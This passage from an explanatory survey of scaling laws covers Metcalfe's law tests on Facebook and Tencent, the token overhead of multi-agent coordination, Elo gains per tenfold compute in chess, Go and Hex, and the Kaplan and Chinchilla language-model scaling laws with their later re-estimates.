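The best-fitting law depends on when the data end. For Facebook, the square law fits best in records that end by 2013, and the cube law fits best in longer ones. For Tencent, the cube law becomes the best fit with data through 2017, and the fourth-power law with data through 2019. The best fit also changed for two smaller networks, Weibo and LinkedIn, from n log n to n². Zhang and Xu suggest that subgroups of the kind Reed described make growth faster than the square law predicts. But the rise in the exponent over time could also mean that something other than the number of users is raising revenue.

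Tencent's last year of data supports this second explanation. Its users fell from 1.91 billion in 2018 to 1.89 billion in 2019, while its revenue rose from $45.5 billion to $54.1 billion. A law in which value depends only on n and rises with it cannot produce that result. Facebook's revenue per user rose from $8.97 in 2014 to $30.70 in 2020. Some of the increase may reflect a more valuable network, but a company can also earn more per user by showing more advertisements or targeting them better. *Network Effects in Facebook* finds that value per user grew faster than Metcalfe's law implies between 2011 and 2017 and concludes that network effects were strong, but better advertising could have produced the same pattern. As with Wright's law and Moore's law, it is hard to separate the effect of size from a trend over time in these records, because users and revenue rose together.

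Revenue is also a poor measure of what a network is worth to its members. Advertisers supplied 97.9% of Facebook's revenue in 2020 and most users paid nothing, so the accounts don't show how much users benefited from the service. *Networks Revenues and Enterprise Value Metcalfe's Law Revisited* finds that the square law fits Facebook best but the linear law suits Netflix. The theory predicts this, because Netflix viewers don't use the service to contact one another. However, Netflix charges each subscriber a monthly fee, so its revenue would be roughly proportional to its number of subscribers with or without a network effect.

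The same data cast doubt on the break-even formula, which assumes that costs grow in proportion to n. Zhang, Liu and Xu found that both companies' costs grew as n², and in the later study n³ fitted better. According to the later fits, Facebook's costs are about two-thirds of its revenue at every size, so there would be no break-even size. But a company's total spending is a poor measure of the cost of connecting one more user, because it includes research and expansion that the company chooses to pay for when it is rich.

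Forecasts of the number of users, n, were little more accurate. The S-curve that the 2015 study fitted to Facebook's growth leveled off at 1.45 billion users. Facebook had 2.80 billion by 2020, and Zhang and Xu raised the curve's ceiling to 3.03 billion.

### Groups of AI agents

Although a language model is also a network, Metcalfe's law gives no reason to expect its ability to grow as the square of its size. Most parameters are the strengths of connections between artificial neurons, so doubling the number of parameters roughly doubles the number of connections, whereas doubling the number of users roughly quadruples the possible connections between them. The law also gives no reason to expect a critical mass of parameters, because critical mass in a communication network depends on people deciding whether to join.

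Cooperating AI agents are a closer match. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, and developers can split a task among several agents that send one another messages. A link between people is often valuable in itself, but each message between agents working on one task uses compute, because one model must write it and another must read it. If agents take turns and each reads everything written so far, the second reads one contribution, the third reads two, and n agents read n(n − 1)/2 in total. Metcalfe's law uses this count of pairs to estimate a network's value, but here it measures how much the agents must read. Fred Brooks used the same count in 1975 to explain why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later.

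*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) measured this overhead by comparing teams of three or four agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with a single agent. Li rewrote each team member's role as a "skill", a set of instructions that the single agent could follow. On school mathematics problems, for example, one team member broke the problem into steps, a second solved it and a third checked the answer, while the single agent did all three in one response. Across three benchmarks, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long on average. Its accuracy was two percentage points lower in mathematics and four points higher on questions that required combining several facts. Both versions scored 100% on programming, but that test checked only whether the code was valid, not whether it worked.

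Most of the savings came from not sending the same background to every agent. Li notes that the method cannot replace teams whose members need to work independently in parallel, hold private information, argue opposing sides or run on different models. The experiment shows that coordination can use more than half of a small team's tokens, but it does not show how performance changes as a team grows.

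A single agent also has a scaling problem, because it must pick the right skill from a list. Li gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lists of 5 to 200 artificial skills, each with a short description, and tasks that each matched one skill. Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted the results with the formula accuracy = α/(1 + (S/κ)^γ), where S is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a short list, κ is the number of skills at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ sets how steeply it falls. The fitted κ was 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o.

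Li calls this decline a phase transition, but the fitted curve has no break. For GPT-4o-mini, fitted accuracy falls from about 90% at 20 skills to 70% at 50, 45% at 100 and 20% at 200. A developer who needs 80% accuracy would reach the limit somewhere between 20 and 50 skills, and one who can accept 50% would reach it near 90. Both models date from 2024, so these numbers are a poor guide to what current models can handle.

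Similar skills caused much of the difficulty. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When Li replaced these with ten pairs of similar skills, such as adding numbers and averaging them, accuracy fell by 18% to 30%. In a longer list taken from the same subjects, each skill closely resembles more of the others. If a fixed share of pairs are easy to confuse, going from 20 skills to 200 raises the number of confusing pairs about a hundredfold, because the total number of pairs rises from 190 to 19,900.

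Li proposes grouping skills into categories, so that the model first chooses a category and then a skill within it. The paper's initial results support this. For example, 200 skills could form 20 categories of ten. If the model made each choice with 90% accuracy and the errors were independent, it would find the right skill 81% of the time instead of 20%. It would do worse if the categories were easy to confuse.

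## Board games: playing strength against compute

Board games offer a more direct measure of performance than tests of Metcalfe's law, where researchers had to use revenue as a stand-in for a network's value. Two programs can play each other thousands of times, and the results show how much stronger one is. Chess also has a long record, because programmers have been writing complete chess programs since 1957.

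### The Elo scale

Chess federations rank players by Elo rating, a number calculated from the results of past games. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated D points higher has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game. That is 50% with no lead, 64% with a lead of 100 points, 76% with 200 and 91% with 400. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten times as many points as the opponent, and a player with an 800-point lead a hundred times as many.

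The rating is a logarithm of playing strength: rating = 400·log₁₀(strength). *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares strength to a number of lottery tickets. If one player holds ten tickets and the other holds one, a single draw decides the game, and the first player is favored ten to one.

If Elo ratings rise by c points with each tenfold increase in compute, strength grows as compute^(c/400). When c is 240, for example, the exponent is 0.6, and ten times the compute makes a program about four times as strong. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that some power laws went unnoticed because researchers had plotted Elo, which makes them look logarithmic.

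Strength can grow steadily while results against one opponent hardly change. A program rated 1,000 points below the world champion has an expected score of 0.3% against the champion, which rises to only 1.7% after the program gains 300 points. Games against weaker opponents would show the improvement clearly.

### Sixty years of programs

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared performance with computing power in five fields. In chess, using programs from 1957 to 2019, the researchers found a gain of 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power. The team behind IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had assumed 200 points when planning its hardware. In Go, using data since 1990, the researchers found a gain of 246 points for the same increase.

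The other three fields were practical. With each tenfold increase in computing power, the error in three-day temperature forecasts fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit and scores for protein structure prediction rose by 6.7 points out of 100, though the protein data came from only five systems. The oil company BP's success rate in exploratory offshore drilling rose by 43 percentage points. This last figure is the least convincing because it depends on the assumption that, with constant computing power, the success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points every year.

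Equal steps in chess performance take multiplied compute, partly because each additional move a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it must examine. If each player always had 10 possible moves, a program would have to examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. Multiplying compute by 100 would therefore add two moves, however far ahead the program already searches. Similarly, doubling a weather model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the compute.

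The linear trend in weather forecast error cannot continue indefinitely, because it would take the average three-day error from 3.0°F in 2017 to zero after nine more tenfold increases in compute. A power law that cuts the error by 8% with each tenfold increase fits the record about as well.

Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess performance to computing power. But software improved over the same decades, so some of that gain probably came from better programs. The paper cites a test suggesting that a modern chess program could have played at the world champion's level on a 1994 personal computer, years before Deep Blue did so with far more hardware. The 242-point gain is therefore better understood as the combined effect of faster machines and the software written for them.

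### Jones's experiments with Hex

Experiments can separate the effect of compute from the effect of changes in learning method by using the same method throughout. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns entirely from games against itself. The network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network learns from the improved moves.

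The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and ran about 700 million games between them. The best agents also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could set the rating of perfect play at zero.

On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute is flat at first, then rises by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, then goes flat again. Agents play no better than at random on the first flat stretch and perfectly on the second. Jones looked for spikes, which might have meant that a network had learned some key insight, and found none. Jones cautions that this smoothness may be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

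Each one-step increase in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones writes that the compute needed for the first signs of progress grows fourfold, but the published curve parameters imply about twofold. By those parameters, compute must increase about threefold to go from random to perfect play on a 3×3 board, and more than 4,000-fold on a 9×9 board. An experimenter who tested budgets ten times apart could easily mistake the gradual improvement on the 3×3 board for a sudden jump.

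Jones also fitted the curves to small boards alone and used them to predict the results on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error shrank roughly exponentially as Jones added board sizes to the fit. Most scaling studies extrapolate only to larger budgets, but this one also extrapolated to harder problems.

A program can also use compute while it plays, by searching more continuations before each move. On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times the compute could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play. Some form of this trade is also possible with language models. But for any one network, the gains from searching level off. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a chess network's rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, and the last tenfold increase in searches added 137 points.

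### Other games

Jones noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. That model gives exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, which *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses as a benchmark for language-model agents. Hex fits the model only approximately, since its slope of 500 points implies that an agent with twice the compute wins 70% of the time.

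Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, and found a slope of about 220 points in both. The line stayed straight until the agents came close to perfect play. Neumann and Gros could not explain why the slope for Hex was more than twice as steep, but suggested that the type of game or the shape of the networks might matter.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They calculated Elo ratings by comparing agents on the same levels and treating the higher-scoring agent on each level as the winner. Lines fitted to runs of up to 10^17 FLOP overestimated the ratings at 10^19 FLOP by about 80 points in both games, so the agents did only as well as the lines predicted for a little under half the compute. In Craftax,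 the last tenfold increase in compute added only about 100 points, so the gains may have been starting to slow. Average game scores were much harder to predict than Elo because they do not rise evenly as agents learn.

| Programs | Compute counted | Elo points per tenfold increase | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1957–2019 | Playing | 242 | 60% | Thompson and colleagues |
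| Go, since 1990 | Playing | 246 | 60% | Thompson and colleagues |
| Hex | Training | about 500 | 70% | Jones |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training | about 220 | 59% | Neumann and Gros |
| Starpilot | Training | 241 | 60% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Craftax | Training | 224 | 60% | Zheng and colleagues |

Most of these slopes are very similar, but that may be a coincidence. The chess and Go figures include gains from decades of software improvements, while the others come from experiments with a single learning method.

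Larger networks can also make a program worse. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that ratings in checkers and the African game Oware rose steadily with network size and then abruptly began to fall. The decline did not happen because the programs had reached perfect play, since agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings. Both games remove pieces until few are left, so the same simple endings occur often. The larger Oware networks got better at judging these endings and worse at judging openings, which matter more. This explanation is tentative, because leaving late positions out of the training data did not solve the problem.

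### Deep Blue and the human range

In May 1997 Deep Blue, which could examine 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. No computer had won a match against a reigning champion under standard tournament conditions before, but chess programs had been getting stronger fairly steadily for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the best ratings on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, put programs four years ahead of the trend, partly because of new hardware.

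That list covers programs running on standard hardware, so it excludes Deep Blue's special machine. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, had 2851. It also notes that beating Kasparov did not prove that Deep Blue had the higher rating. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the cost of the hardware used for computer chess peaked around the Kasparov matches and then fell. IBM's spending may therefore have brought the victory over Kasparov forward by as much as nine years.

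A match also makes gradual improvement look more sudden. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 rating points a year, so a typical program would take about 11 years to go from 200 points behind a champion to 200 points ahead. Its expected score in a single game would rise from 24% to 76%. In a seven-game match without draws, its chance of winning at least four games, and so the match, would rise from 6% to 94%.

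Programs have continued to improve since then. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the program Stockfish a rating of 3652 in April 2026, compared with a human record of 2882. The gap is approximate because humans and programs get their ratings from different pools of opponents. Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion, so extra strength no longer makes much difference to the result of such a match.

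AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to pass through the human range, starting from a beginner's rating of around 800 in 1957. The early ratings are poorly sourced, but the estimate is plausible, since climbing from 800 to 2902 at 37.6 points a year would take 56 years. For Go, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017. The blog post *where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse* treats these records as evidence against the idea that AI would move quickly from the level of the weakest humans to that of the strongest.

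### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Go programs passed through the top of the human range much faster than chess programs did. In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first victory by a program over a professional without a handicap. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, 4–1 in 2016, and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. At their average pace, chess programs would have needed about 17 years to climb from a professional rating of 2200 to Kasparov's.

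Part of the difference was spending on hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that an event in November 2014 used two-core laptops, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips less than a year later. A chart of the best programs by date combines results from these different machines, so a sudden rise in spending looks like a sudden rise in ability.

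Match hardware explains only part of AlphaGo's lead over other Go programs. Running on a single machine, it won 99.8% of its games against them, which implies a lead of about 1,080 Elo points. At 246 points per tenfold increase in compute, the older programs would have needed about 24,000 times as much to catch up. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) notes that those programs used neither deep learning nor graphics chips. AlphaGo's neural networks probably account for most of its lead, but training them also took a lot of compute, which a comparison of match hardware leaves out.

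A new method had changed the returns to compute in Go once before. From about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info, faster processors barely helped Go programs. In 2006 programmers introduced UCT, a search method that concentrates on the moves that have worked best so far, and additional processors became useful again. A forecast based on measurements from before 2006 would have badly underestimated what more compute could do.

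AlphaGo therefore combined a jump in method with a rise in spending. A forecaster in 2014 could have estimated the effect of spending from the historical slope, at which a thousandfold increase in computing power added about 740 rating points. But the forecaster could not have predicted from the ratings when a company would pay for that increase, or how much neural networks would add.

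## Language-model loss: the scaling laws of 2020 to 2026

Researchers could rate board-game networks by having them play each other. Language modeling has no such contest, so researchers usually track a model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting the next token. Loss is easy to measure, and it falls so regularly with scale that developers use it to plan their largest training runs. They still disagree about how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text, how long the trend can last and how much a fall in loss matters.

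### The first power laws

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu studied translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on subsets of the same data, roughly doubling the subset each time, and searched for the best model size at each step. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

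In all four fields, the error fell as a power law in the amount of training data. Earlier theory predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1, so doubling the data would cut the error by 29% or 50%. The measured exponents were much closer to zero. For models that predicted the next word, the exponent was −0.066, so doubling the data cut the loss by only 4.4%.

Two very different network designs had almost the same exponent for predicting words. Better designs lowered the whole curve by a few percent but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues also saw image classifiers do no better than guessing until they had about 25 examples per category. The team expected every curve to flatten again at some minimum error, but did not see this in any of their real tasks.

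Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, extended this work to model size and compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding tables, which convert tokens into lists of numbers. Loss followed a power law in each resource as long as the others were plentiful.

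| Resource | Exponent | Cut in loss from doubling it | Cut in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | −0.076 | 5.1% | 16% |
| Training data | −0.095 | 6.4% | 20% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | −0.050 | 3.4% | 11% |

The compute trend covered eight orders of magnitude. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, which changed by only a few percent when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40.

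Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. By their estimate, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, so ten times the compute calls for a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict Kaplan and colleagues' own exponents, since loss falls faster with data than with model size. They still favored larger models because these learned more from each token, so the most compute-efficient way to reach a given loss was to train a very large model and stop early. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

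### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that such models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

One of their methods was to fix a compute budget and train models of many sizes, each on as much text as the budget allowed. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters to make good use of their text and the largest were trained on too little. Across nine budgets, the best model size grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget. Two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both should be roughly three times as large.

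To test this, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It did better on almost every test and needed about a quarter as much compute to run. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its training compute, but the team had no other runs at that scale to check the exact ratio of tokens to parameters.

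### Dividing a budget

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite training data. Together these two terms make up the reducible loss. The constants A and B set the size of the terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

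Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token: 2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out how to adjust the parameter. The total compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed budget, D = C/(6N), so a larger model must train on less text. Substituting this into the formula gives

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β.

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

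α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

At this point, a 1% larger model reduces the loss by as much as 1% more data would. Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

With these values, both terms of the reducible loss shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The exponent for compute is then −(0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about −0.1535. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.1535)).

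According to the formula, Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Its size term was 0.05 and its data term 0.25, so a larger model trained on the same data could have lowered the loss by at most 0.05. For Chinchilla, the terms are 0.08 and 0.16. Its smaller size raises the predicted loss by 0.03, but its additional training data lowers it by 0.09.

Developers often choose a smaller model than this calculation recommends, because the calculation ignores the compute needed to run the model after training. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that smaller models take less compute to run. A later estimate of the constants implies that a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with about 30% more training compute, while using about half as much compute per answer. For a model with millions of users, the savings outweigh the extra training compute.

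### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference between their results and Kaplan's on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, but Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every run, however early it stopped. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They copied the main features of Kaplan's set-up, then corrected them one at a time.

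| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate over the actual length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

Warmup is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. In Kaplan's runs, warmup lasted so long that some small models reached their best stopping point before it ended. The learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann's team had blamed made little difference, and the last set-up matched the team's result without lowering the learning rate.

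Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explain most of the gap without large experiments. Kaplan's team had left embeddings out of the parameter count. This hardly matters for large models, but embeddings make up half of a model that has about 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan's team had trained, left out the embeddings, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

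The two papers disagree about how much of the gap comes from counting. In Porian's experiments, counting the last layer closed less than half of the gap. Either way, details that mattered only in small models changed the slope of a line that looked straight over many orders of magnitude, and developers extrapolated from it to models hundreds of times larger.

### Re-estimating the constants

Chinchilla's formula also had an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. The published formula fitted these points poorly and implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20, the ratio their other two methods supported.

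Part of the problem came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical data set. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed. The early stop explained why the reported margins of error were too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Refitting gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the optimal model for Chinchilla's compute budget has about 72 billion parameters and is trained on 18 tokens per parameter, almost exactly what the team had built. The exponent for compute becomes −0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 90.

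The new estimate has a higher floor, so it is not more optimistic at every level of compute. At 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute, the published formula predicts a loss of 1.77, whereas the new estimate implies that no amount of compute could bring the loss below 1.82. The two predictions for Chinchilla itself differ by only about 2%, which shows how hard it is to estimate the floor from runs with losses far above it.

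The choice of training runs also affects the fit. If every model in a study trains on 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data rise together, and the fit cannot separate their effects on loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs with compute-optimal ratios and used them to predict runs with other ratios. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, Chinchilla's formula averaged 0.78 and Kaplan's 0.50.

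Chinchilla's formula also assumes that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found in an existing set of 404 training runs that larger models benefit slightly more from extra data. They propose raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Setting k to 1 gives Chinchilla's formula. On the study's own 134 training runs at Meta, the extra parameter reduced the average error in predicting much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the existing set of runs, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The two formulas give similar losses for balanced runs, but the token-to-parameter ratios they recommend diverge as scale increases, differing 100-fold at the scale of frontier models.

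### The scaling paradox

In an essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a "scaling paradox" in which the scaling laws are impressively precise and long-lasting but the returns they describe are poor. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, Kaplan's exponent of −0.050 means that the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times (2^20) as much compute. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it needs grows that steeply. Ord adds that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before it, and that people in any other field would expect such an increase to bring a visible improvement.

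Ord argues that Chinchilla's results are even worse, because the curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line on a log-log plot, but a floor in the loss produces this kind of bend. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so its small exponent partly reflects loss that no model could remove. Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's formula to data generated from Chinchilla's and got exponents between −0.066 and −0.069, although the reducible loss in their data was falling with exponents of −0.155 to −0.178. The compute needed therefore still rises steeply, as roughly the sixth power of accuracy if accuracy is measured from the floor. If training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year and training costs 3.5-fold, as Epoch AI estimates, extra compute alone would take between two and three years to halve the reducible loss, and the cost of a training run would rise more than 20-fold. Ord cites an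 Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, which would reduce the time to about a year and a half and the rise in cost to between six- and eightfold.

One reply to Ord is that a small fall in loss can bring a large practical gain. Loss is an average per token, so small differences add up over a passage. When loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the typical probability of the right token rises from 13.5% to 15.0%, and the probability the model assigns to the actual text over 100 tokens becomes about 22,000 times higher.

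Chinchilla's loss was typically about 4% lower than Gopher's on 19 collections of text, but its error rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, was about a fifth lower (32.4% against 40.0%). Hoffmann and colleagues caution that Chinchilla trained on four times as much text, some of which may have overlapped with the text used to measure the loss. If so, the true difference in loss was even smaller compared with the gain on MMLU.

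Ord accepts much of this reply. He suggests that profits could rise much faster than technical measures of quality, and that early supporters of scaling thought spending could grow thousands of times larger before it stopped being worthwhile. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the value of a lower loss, which the scaling law does not measure.

### Bends and breaks

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their compute trend had to end, because their recommended allocation increased data so slowly that the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP and a loss of 1.7, though the compute figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Chinchilla used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, close to that estimate, but its more balanced allocation largely avoids the contradiction. If data grows as C^0.5,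 the loss limit set by the data law falls as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the compute law predicts.

Both studies also show smaller departures. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their curve and got different predictions from each. Kaplan and colleagues noted a "conspicuous lump" in their curve at about 10^15 FLOP, where the best network goes from one layer to two. They left one-layer networks out of their fit and saw no deviation at the largest scales they tested.

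*Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, the 2022 paper that joins several power laws end to end, offers a formula for such curves. With one break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here y is the error, x is the resource and a is the floor. Well below the break at d, the last factor is close to 1 and the reducible error falls as x^(−c₀). Well above it, the reducible error falls as x^(−(c₀+c₁)). The constant f sets how gradual the change is. If c₀ is zero, the curve starts flat and then begins to fall, as with the image classifiers that needed 25 examples per category. Each extra break adds another factor with its own d, c and f. If c₀ and c₁ were both 0.05, a forecaster with data from well below the break would expect a tenfold increase in x to cut the reducible error by 11%, but well above the break the same increase would cut it by 21%.

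Some bends only reflect poor training settings. Hestness and colleagues found that their largest language models did worse than the power law predicted, then closed much of the gap by adjusting the learning rate and the number of examples per step. Porian and colleagues, by contrast, found that better settings improved their small models a lot and their large ones only slightly, so a study that tunes its small models poorly will overestimate the returns to scale.

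### Running out of text

By Hoffmann's estimate, a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on 216 trillion. A developer who has only 21 trillion tokens of good text can therefore follow the recommended split between model size and data only up to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The need for text grows smoothly, but the developer reaches a threshold when it exceeds the supply.

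With the formula's published exponents, the size term makes up 45% of the reducible loss at the best split of compute between model size and data, and the data term the other 55%. If the supply of text stops growing, a larger model can remove at most that 45%, however much compute the developer uses.

Developers can get more training out of limited text by repeating or rewriting it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much this helps, using models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. They trained some models on the same text many times and others on paraphrases written by another language model. They calculated how much fresh text would have lowered the loss by the same amount.

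Their formula replaces D in the data term with

D·(1 + R·(1 − e^(−r/R))),

where r is the amount of repeated or rewritten text as a multiple of the fresh text. The first repeated tokens are worth almost as much as fresh ones, but the total benefit can never exceed R times the original text. If R is 4, three extra passes through the text are worth 2.1 times its length in fresh text, and endless passes are worth 4 times.

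R shrinks as models grow and as fresh text becomes more plentiful. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted R is about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters. Extrapolating the formula gives about 2 for 3 billion parameters and 0.6 for 70 billion. The last figure would mean a model of Chinchilla's size could gain less from endless repetition than from doubling its fresh text. That figure is very uncertain, because a 70-billion-parameter model is more than 100 times the size of the largest model Qin and colleagues trained.

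Paraphrasing worked better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and worse for those above about 190 million. The paraphrases came from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, so paraphrases from a stronger model might work better. The formula also doesn't account for harm from repetition. Qin and colleagues mention work by Lovelace and others on cases where too many passes over the data make the loss rise again.

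### Do the exponents ever change?

If exponents depend on the data or the network design, developers could look for ways to steepen the curve. According to the most common theories, loss follows a power law because patterns in the training data also follow one, so different data should give different exponents. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that general features of current language models fix the exponents at 1/3 for data, 1/3 for model size and 1/6 for compute. On this view, changes in data and design affect only the coefficients, such as A and B.

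| Source | Size exponent α | Data exponent β | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 | 91 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 49 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 0.171 | 57 times |
| Liu and Gore (theory) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 64 times |

Liu and Gore show that their fixed exponents fit three families of models well, including Chinchilla's. Quite different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Qin and colleagues' data exponent challenges the fixed exponents more directly, since its 95% confidence interval, 0.40 to 0.47, excludes 1/3. But their models were small, and Liu and Gore expect exact agreement only for large, well-trained ones.

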